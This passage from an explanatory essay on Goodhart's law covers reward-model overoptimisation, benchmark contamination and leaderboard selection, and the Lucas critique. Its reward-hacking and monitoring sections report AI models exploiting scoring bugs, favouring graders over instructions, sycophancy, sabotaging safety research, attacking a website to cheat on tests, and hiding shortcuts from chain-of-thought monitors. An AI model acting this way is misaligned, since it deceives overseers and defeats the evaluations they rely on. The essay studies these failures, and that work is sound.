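Rafailov and colleagues later studied methods that skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices. They trained language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and runs with a loose limit on divergence often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' second curve fitted the results well, although a quadratic in $d$, the shape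 of their first curve, did about equally well. The problem evidently persists without an explicit score because the training data still imply a score.

### When a KL penalty protects

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the chatbot closer to the answers for which the reward model had data. Gao and colleagues found that this worked no better than stopping training early. The penalty let the proxy score rise further for a given divergence, but the gold score at that divergence stayed the same. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

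As with selection, whether the penalty can protect the goal in principle depends on whether the tails are light or heavy. Kwa and colleagues split the reward into the goal plus an error. If the two are independent, both have light tails and the goal has no upper limit, then the goal rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an enormous average reward and barely diverge from the original model, but do no better on the goal than it did.

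A chatbot can raise its average reward by very rarely giving an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose it must raise the average by at least 10 through answers that score above a very high threshold. About 1% of its answers must score above the threshold if it is 1,000, and about one in 100,000 if it is a million. The table gives the divergence this requires, in nats, for two possible distributions of the original chatbot's rewards.

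| Original distribution of rewards | Bar at 1,000 | Bar at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Power law, exponent 3.5, minimum 1 | 0.12 | 0.0002 |

Answers above the higher bar are initially so improbable under the exponential distribution that making them slightly common incurs a large penalty. They are less improbable under the power law. As the bar rises, the required frequency of these answers falls faster than the penalty per answer grows, so the total penalty goes to zero and no penalty of this form can prevent the model from producing them.

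The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the risk is greater when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value, as some do. Training could adjust the quality of ordinary answers, how often freak answers occur and how extreme they are. Under a cap, making the freak answers more extreme raises the score most, even if that means lowering the quality of ordinary answers.

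The paper tests two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normal, hence light-tailed. A direct search for extremely high-scoring strings found little to exploit, since a chatbot that gave the best one 1% of the time would have diverged by 13 nats to gain only 0.03 in average reward. On random text, the smaller model's scores also looked light-tailed, while Starling's were harder to classify. Nobody can search every possible text, but the tests give no sign that these reward models are heavy-tailed enough for the trick to work.

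Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They mention another possibility in a footnote, that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

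### Stopping before the fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall without any noise. It describes each behaviour by how often it leads to each action in each situation. Any reward is then a weighted sum of those frequencies, so it corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of behaviours. The achievable behaviours form a solid with flat faces in that space, and the goal and the proxy are two directions with an angle between them.

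In a toy case with two quantities, accuracy and polish, the goal is accuracy alone and the proxy is accuracy plus twice the polish. The two quantities can add up to at most 3. Training starts with both at zero and follows the steepest increase in the proxy, which adds two units of polish for every unit of accuracy. The goal also improves until the total reaches the limit, at accuracy 1 and polish 2. After that, the proxy can rise only by replacing accuracy with polish, so training continues along the limit until polish is 3 and accuracy is 0. Over this last stretch, the proxy rises from 5 to 6 while the goal falls from 1 to 0.

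The proxy was a good guide while everything could improve at once, but it stopped being one when improving one thing meant making another worse. The proxy itself stayed the same and was measured correctly throughout. If the angle between proxy and goal is small, moving along the boundary of what is achievable is less likely to lead away from the goal.

This picture gives a rule for when to stop training. If a developer is confident that the angle is at most $\theta$, training should end once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible gain. In the toy case, the angle is 63° and the steepest gain is 2.24, so the threshold is 2.0. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit over the first stretch and only 0.71 over the second, so the rule stops training exactly at the boundary.

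Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly generated goals and proxies. Without the rule, performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, a decline that never happened when the rule was used. The 19.3% figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often real training runs go wrong.

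The rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as continuing would reduce the reward under *any* goal within the angle. If the goal in the toy case had been polish alone, which lies well within 63° of the proxy, stopping at the boundary would have lost a third of the achievable value with no benefit. The rule also needs a reliable bound on the angle, because it may offer no protection if $\theta$ is too small.

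A developer who can measure the goal on a sample of answers can be less pessimistic. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use such measurements with best-of-$n$ and related methods, which leave the model unchanged and only choose among its answers. Suppose an answer's value equals its score percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of scores belong to worthless answers. A random answer has an average value of 0.45. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers raises the average to its peak of 0.62, but choosing from 50 lowers it to 0.07. Their HedgeTune algorithm estimates where the peak lies from answers that have both a proxy score and a true one. The true scores could come from a stronger judge that is too slow for everyday use.

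Khalaf and colleagues also consider a softer form of best-of-$n$, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. HedgeTune sets how strongly it favours them. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, this method raised the true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-$n$, starting at about 50 candidates. It also recovered the peak in a more realistic experiment with trained reward models. When the proxy was always at odds with the goal, the right setting ignored the score.

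They support the method with a theorem that, for any bounded goal, the expected result changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 90th score percentiles and those in the top 0.1%, and the rest are worthless. The chance of picking a good one rises, falls and rises again, from 40% with one candidate to 61% with three, 14% with twenty and 99% with five thousand. Such goals may be uncommon, but a search for a single turning point could settle on the wrong one.

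### Reward hacking since 2025

Most of these experiments used models that are small and old by today's standards. Researchers use the term reward hacking for any way of scoring highly that the designers did not intend, including overoptimisation. Reward hacking has since appeared in widely used products.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company withdrew it within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provisionally concludes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour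 to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of those results. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were misleading. No evaluation in the release process tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that removes only the ratings from training, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem.

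OpenAI traced another case more precisely. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) identifies the main source as a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the personality, where the reward did not apply. Developers then reused some model-written answers as training examples, which increased the mentions further. A reward model's mistakes can therefore spread to settings where developers did not apply it.

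A small experiment shows how badly a crude score can fail even with a KL penalty. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The score climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. Almost all of the drop came from missing answers. The model was supposed to give its verdict at the end, but it wrote until it hit the length limit, so 89% of its replies contained no properly formatted answer, up from 10%. Gao and colleagues saw an initial improvement in their experiment, but there was none here because the score had hardly any connection with the goal from the start. Sahoo and Shenk don't yet know whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself.

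In programming tasks, the score usually comes from an automated test, and here Gao and colleagues' warning about deliberate manipulation looks well founded. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR notes that the models knew users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR comparison in which a model hacked the task 80% of the time under the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat and 95% when asked to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

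Rogero also reports a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which the model o3 faced conflicts between its instructions and what it believed the grader would reward. It favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as training progressed. A model that has information about the grader can exploit the grader's weakness directly, rather than drifting towards it as in the case of long answers. A smooth curve fitted to gradual drift may not predict this.

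Anthropic found that a model which learned to hack its rewards also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero, RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual conversation but left it in more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable, so that it was at least not learning to disobey. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and it has known gaps. Making the tests harder to exploit also reduces hacking. Penalising what models write in their reasoning, however, can teach them to hide it.

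It is less clear that more capable models hack more. Gao and colleagues compared chatbots of two sizes and found that the larger one overoptimised no more than the smaller. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model overoptimised most. Rogero surveyed recent coding tests. In two of them, more capable models hacked more, with exceptions for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other. In a third, more capable models hacked less. He is more confident that the hacks have become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the website Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

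Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue theoretically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a disaster if it pursues a fixed, imperfect objective concerned only with outcomes. Simple or random behaviour is harmless under these conditions because causing a disaster takes skill. Writing a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the disaster and still produces something valuable, much as stopping optimisation at the peak does in Gao and colleagues' curves. The proof assumes that the objective stays fixed, which developers try to avoid by collecting new human judgements partway through training.

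## Test scores and monitoring signals that developers train on

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to predict how it will behave. The developer can test it on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. The score should predict how well the model will do on similar tasks from users. The developer can also use a monitor, a person or program that watches the model work and looks for problems such as cheating. Benchmarks and monitors both predict behaviour best when their results don't affect how the model is developed.

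How a model is developed usually depends on its test scores and monitoring signals. Test questions get into the training data, developers release whichever version scores best, or training directly rewards a good score or monitor reading.

### Test questions in the training data

Companies train language models on text from the web, where public benchmarks often appear with their answers. A model trained on a benchmark question can reproduce the answer without working it out. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a translation benchmark, notes that researchers can sometimes detect this contamination afterwards but can't undo it.

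*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and its reference answer when neither was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including one problem's misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

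When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

The adjusted score is a poor guide to ability, though, because it marks a leaked question wrong even if the model could have solved it. On GSM8K it cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, but with 80% of the questions counted as wrong, no model could score above 20%. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and 86% of the others. The leak is beyond doubt, but its effect on the score is uncertain, and the gap between those two figures may understate the benefit of recall, since a model can remember a question without reciting it in full.

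*CoEval* (2026) measured the effect by deliberately leaking test questions into training. It trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions, which raised the model's score on them from 0.63 to 1.00. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.74. More than half of the gain on the public questions was therefore real skill at such questions. The rest was enough to put the model ahead of the far more capable GPT-4o-mini on the public questions, but not on the fresh ones.

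Rewording familiar questions is another way to check whether models are recalling answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, so that they referred to their subject indirectly. The accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 in both law and ethics. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the indirect wording was harder to follow.

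Leaked tests can also change what a model does for its users. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that sets computer tasks and marks them with hidden tests. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, which its predecessor never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these requirements, the model still followed the original requirement. A user who wants something slightly different from the benchmark's version of a task could likewise get the benchmark's version.

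### Picking the version that scores best

A developer can make a test's scores misleading without seeing any of its questions, because choosing the version of a model with the highest score favours versions that got lucky on that test (the optimiser's curse). If 50 versions would each answer 80% of similar questions correctly in the long run, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 84% on a 500-question test. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice.

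It can be much larger if each score guides the next submission. Imagine a secret test of $n$ yes-or-no questions that reports only a total score. Someone who knows nothing submits $k$ sets of random answers, reverses every set that scored below half, and then answers each question by majority vote. After the reversals, each set is right slightly more than half the time on this particular test, by $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The expected accuracy is roughly

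$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With 1,000 questions, 10 submissions give 53% and 1,000 submissions give 79%. On new questions the same method gets 50%. Keeping the questions secret therefore protects a test only if its owner also limits how often people can check their scores.

The best-documented case of developers picking the highest-scoring version of a model comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test several private versions of a model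 and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting several variants of a model and publishing only the best score. Two identical copies of one of the researchers' own models scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

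Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising, but it was enough to move a model several places. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Private versions usually differ, so part of the winner's lead will be real. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

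Developers can train on the kinds of questions that Chatbot Arena visitors ask, although memorising old questions should help little because visitors keep asking new ones. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received less than a third. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. The added Arena data had limited benefits on other tasks. The higher score may therefore be a fair predictor of how Arena visitors will vote, but it is a much weaker predictor of how the model will perform elsewhere.

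### Which comparisons hold up on fresh tests

An older result from image recognition is more reassuring. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the ranking of models largely held, and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that years of reuse had not caused the drop.

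In some recent comparisons of language models, the models that scored higher on a public test also tended to score higher on a private or altered version. *GIM* (2026) tested 47 model configurations on the public and private parts of a new benchmark. Scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public part. However, because the benchmark was new, developers had probably had little chance to train on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 coding tasks and on altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

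The software company Cognition replaced its own coding benchmark in October 2026. These are the scores that Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives for six models on the old and new tasks:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
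| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Five of the six models kept their order, while SWE-2 dropped from third to last. SWE-2 may have overfitted to the old tasks, but the new ones are also harder. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the marking is stricter. A harder test can widen the gaps between models' scores, and even change their order, if the models differ in how well they handle large tasks.

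These results are consistent if a model's public score is $S=A+b$, where $A$ is its score on fresh tasks of equal difficulty and $b$ is the inflation from leaks, selection and targeted training. If $b$ is about the same for every model, every score is too high but the ranking is correct. Two models swap ranks only when the weaker one's extra inflation exceeds the stronger one's real lead. Image researchers mostly worked on the same public test under the same rules, which would have kept $b$ similar. CoEval's memorising model and an Arena entrant with 27 private versions had much more inflation than their rivals. A ranking is therefore least reliable when the models have similar scores and their developers have had unequal access to the test.

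### Penalising what a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers check this text for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends the practice as a promising but imperfect safeguard. It also warns that the signal may be fragile, and says developers should consider how their decisions affect it.

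Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a case at Google in which training damaged a monitoring signal. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

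The result looks worse in the fuller account in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, but a developer who tracked only the written reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46.

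Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures can't be used to predict the size of the effect elsewhere.

Other kinds of pressure on written reasoning may be less harmful. Developers often train models to reason more briefly, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. This puts pressure on the length of the reasoning but does not directly favour any particular content. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three ways of doing this in three models and found that the reasoning did not always become less useful for oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across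 the model lifecycle?* (2026), however, predicts that written reasoning will become harder to rely on as models grow more capable, though it bases this on two imperfect proxies.

### Keeping a signal useful, and what it costs

A private test is the simplest protection against leaks. M-GATE has a public leaderboard, but its makers keep the questions private and release only examples that are not in use. Outsiders therefore can't inspect the questions or repeat the test, and have to trust whoever runs it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about the risks of depending on private evaluators. Questions are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because evaluators have to send them there. Singh and colleagues note that companies which host their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every question that visitors ask those models. Evaluators can ask a developer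 to promise not to train on such material, but would find it hard to check that the promise was kept.

The alternative is to keep writing new questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a test whose maker kept it off the public web until release, and warns that an unseen benchmark may be partly contaminated within a few months. AI can reduce the work of writing new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and asked three leading models to fill them in. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, which suggests less memorisation. But the researchers suspect that some of the new questions follow a pattern that makes them easier to guess.

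Renewing a test also makes progress harder to track, because nobody can tell directly whether 45% on the new FrontierCode is better than 50% on the old one. Running older models on the new tasks restores the comparison but costs extra. New questions also don't stop companies from testing several private versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Scoring the winning version again with new votes would also remove the luck from its score.

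The usual advice is to leave monitoring signals out of training. Google cites the accidental run as one reason it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback is that a developer who sees a shortcut described in a model's reasoning can't simply penalise the model for writing about it. The developer has to fix whatever led training to reward the shortcut, such as a badly written test.

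*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models to write more informative reasoning. The method rewards text that preserves information about the model's output, without specifying any behaviour for the text to confirm or deny, so a model is not rewarded merely for sounding well behaved. The method substantially restored the signal in models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. It also improved monitors' predictions on three benchmarks for models without this problem. These results are encouraging, but the method still puts training pressure on the signal, so a developer would want other evidence to check them against.

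A monitor that is never used in training still exerts some pressure if developers discard the models that fail it. This pressure is milder than a training penalty because it doesn't teach any model to pass. Suppose a fifth of training runs produce a model that misbehaves, and a monitor catches 90% of those and raises no false alarms. Only 2.4% of the models that pass will then misbehave. But if 99% of runs produce a model that misbehaves, a developer who keeps retraining until one passes will need about nine attempts on average, and 91% of the models that pass will misbehave. A pass after many failures is much weaker evidence of good behaviour than a pass at the first attempt, so the developer needs to count the failures.

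## Policy changes and systems that pursue a target

Google's accidental penalty spoiled a useful warning sign because it applied to what the model wrote about its shortcuts rather than to whatever led the model to take them. Economists and statisticians have studied such failures for much longer, mostly in systems that respond to their surroundings, such as households, central banks and thermostats.

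### Observing and intervening

When air pressure falls, the needle of a barometer moves towards "rain", and rain becomes more likely. Suppose pressure is low on 30% of days. On those days the needle points to rain 90% of the time and it rains 80% of the time. On all other days both figures are 10%. If the needle and the rain have no connection except through the pressure, someone who sees the needle pointing to rain can work out that

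$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{needle at rain})=\frac{0.3\cdot0.9\cdot0.8+0.7\cdot0.1\cdot0.1}{0.3\cdot0.9+0.7\cdot0.1}\approx0.66$$

When the needle points to fair weather, the chance of rain is only 13%. The needle is a good predictor, although it has no effect on the weather.

If someone turns the needle to "rain" by hand, it no longer carries any information about the pressure, so the chance of rain is 31%, the average for all days. Statisticians write this probability as $P(\text{rain}\mid do(\text{needle at rain}))$, where *do* marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. Two variables with a common cause stay correlated until someone sets one of them. The lender likewise set a value rather than observing it when it opened savings accounts for all its new customers.

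A relationship is structural if it stays the same when a policy or decision rule changes. If the policy concerns barometers, the relationship between air pressure and rain is structural, but the relationship between the barometer's needle and rain is not. An experimenter could discover the difference by setting the needle at random on many days and recording the weather. Governments can rarely experiment on a whole economy this way, so they have relied on equations fitted to past data.

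### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists had built large models of national economies from such equations, which described how much households spend, how much firms invest and how wages and prices move. To compare two policies, they put each one into the model and calculated the results. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these calculations gave no useful information about the effects of a new policy, even if the equations had fitted the past perfectly.

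He wrote the models in the general form

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,e_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy at time $t$, $x_t$ is policy, $e_t$ is a random shock and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that economists estimate from past data. The usual procedure changes $x_t$ and keeps $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do. If policy follows a rule with parameters $\lambda$, then $\theta$ is really a function $\theta(\lambda)$. A new rule changes policy and also changes how the economy responds to it.

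Take an economy in which

$$\text{unemployment}=5-0.5\times(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation})$$

with all figures in per cent. While people expect inflation of 2%, the data follow the line $\text{unemployment}=6-0.5\times\text{inflation}$, which seems to offer a bargain: raise inflation from 2% to 4% and unemployment falls from 5% to 4% for good. The table shows what happens if people expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's, and the government gives up after two years.

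| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

Unemployment stays lower only until people expect the higher inflation, and returning to low inflation then causes as much extra unemployment as the policy had prevented. To hold unemployment at 4%, the government would have to raise inflation by another two points every year. If it announced the policy in advance and people believed it, unemployment would not fall at all.

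Even the 0.5 in the equation may depend on policy. In Lucas's own model, sellers see the price of their product rise and can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They produce more only to the extent that they think the change is specific to their market. The share of a surprise increase that they attribute to their own market is

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of prices between markets and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If the two are equal, $w$ is a half. If an erratic government triples $\sigma^2$, then $w$ falls to a quarter, because sellers have learned that a higher price usually means inflation. Surprise inflation then has half its former effect on output, and the 0.5 would become roughly 0.25.

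Lucas makes the same argument about spending. In his example, people spend a fixed share of their long-run income, which they estimate from past income because each year's pay mixes lasting changes with temporary ones. Suppose the share is 90%, people discount the future by about 5% a year, and they have learned from experience to give the latest year's income a weight of 0.3. The equation fitted to their past behaviour then implies that they will spend about $300 of the first $1,000 of a new annual payment. If they know the payment is permanent, they will spend $900 of that first $1,000.

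A temporary policy can have a much larger effect than a permanent one. For example, if firms expect a tax credit for buying machinery to end soon, they have a reason to buy now what they would otherwise have bought later. Lucas considers a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. The standard method treats such a credit as permanent. Under Lucas's assumptions, the credit raises the amount of capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as that method predicts. He thinks the ratio would be somewhat lower in a model with realistic delays in investment.

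The equations can still be useful for short-term forecasting, which Lucas thought they did very well. Forecasters often correct an equation by adding its recent average error to the next forecast. If inflation had stayed at 4% in the example above, a forecaster who corrected the line every year would have been wrong in year 3 and right in every later year. Yet the corrected line would still imply, wrongly, that another two points of inflation would permanently lower unemployment. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

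Lucas proposes estimating $\theta(\lambda)$, the way behaviour depends on the policy rule, and comparing rules that people understand. His theory of spending describes what people are trying to do and what they know, so it can predict how they will respond to a permanent payment. It can't predict their response to a policy designed to fool them, or to a series of unexplained decisions, because nobody knows what they will expect in those cases. He concludes that policymakers who want to foresee how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

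### How much the critique matters in practice

The argument establishes that behaviour can change with policy but not by how much. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) built a database of the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas, and found virtually no evidence for his critique. They also tested an equation for the demand for money in Britain and treat the result as a refutation of the critique. But Goodhart's equation for broad money had broken down in Britain while the narrow measure had remained stable, so a test of one equation may not reveal much about policy in general.

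Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined why old equations had seemed stable in the United States even though the Federal Reserve had changed how it set interest rates. He simulated economies in which people look ahead and understand the current policy rule, so the Lucas critique applies by construction. Each simulation ran for 30 years under a rule like the Fed's earlier policy, then 30 under one like its later policy. He then fitted equations that left out expectations to the simulated data and tested whether they had changed between the two halves.

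The test should indicate a change about 5% of the time even when there is none. Across 18 combinations of economy, policy change and equation, the median rate was 6% and the highest was 16%. When Rudebusch made output about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest rate rose to 45%. He argues that the changes in the fitted equations were themselves quite modest, so the test was not simply too weak to detect large ones.

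They look less modest over the long run, which was Lucas's main concern. In one of Rudebusch's plausible economies, his average estimates imply that holding output 1% above its sustainable level indefinitely would eventually raise inflation by 2.6 percentage points if the data were generated under one estimated Fed rule, and by 0.8 points under another. The short-run responses to a shock that he plots differ much less. The estimates behind this calculation are imprecise, but they suggest that an equation can pass a stability test even when the long-run effect it implies for a permanent policy depends heavily on which rule generated the data.

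Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, dispute the test. It assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the policy change, but a new policy can also make the economy more or less volatile. In their simulations, the resulting change in the size of the errors often stopped the test from detecting real changes. After allowing for this, they found that the Lucas critique mattered in both simulated and American data.

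The two studies also simulated different changes of policy. According to several estimates, the Fed of the 1970s raised interest rates by less than the rise in inflation, which in theory is too little to keep inflation under control. Rudebusch's method needs a stable economy, so he strengthened the response in those estimated rules. Lubik and Surico kept a weak response in the early period and therefore simulated a more drastic break, although they say their argument doesn't depend on it. Rudebusch warns that an equation that has survived past changes may be unsuitable for judging policies outside historical experience.

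Economists responded to Lucas by building models from "deep parameters", such as people's tastes and the technology available to firms, which policy should not affect. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Are Deep Parameters Stable*, tested whether such models are stable when policy changes. Rudebusch reports that they rejected stability for a strongly forward-looking model, and that other researchers rejected it for two others of this type. If a model describes people's goals and expectations wrongly, it is no more reliable than the older equations.

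### Controllers that hide their own effects

A thermostat never changes its rule, but the correlations it produces can be just as misleading. Take a house where the indoor temperature equals the outdoor temperature plus whatever the heating adds, with a thermostat that holds it at exactly 20°C:

| Outdoors | Heating adds | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| 5°C | 15°C | 20°C |
| 10°C | 10°C | 20°C |

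The indoor temperature never varies, so it has no correlation with the heating, although the heating is all that keeps the house warm. The heating has a perfect negative correlation with the outdoor temperature. Someone who mistook correlations for causes would think that the heating cools the street and has no effect on the house. If they turned the heating off when it was 0°C outside, the house would cool to 0°C.

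A slightly worse thermostat can make heating appear to cool the house. Suppose it makes up for only 90% of any change in the weather. When it gets 10°C colder outside, the heating adds another 9°C and the house still cools by 1°C. The house is therefore coldest when the heating is working hardest, and indoor temperature and heating have a correlation of −1. If the furnace sometimes gave slightly too much or too little heat for reasons unrelated to the weather, those errors would act as small accidental experiments and reveal the true effect, but very precise control eliminates them.

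Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of a common type:

$$\frac{dO}{dt}=k(R-P)\qquad\qquad P=O+D$$

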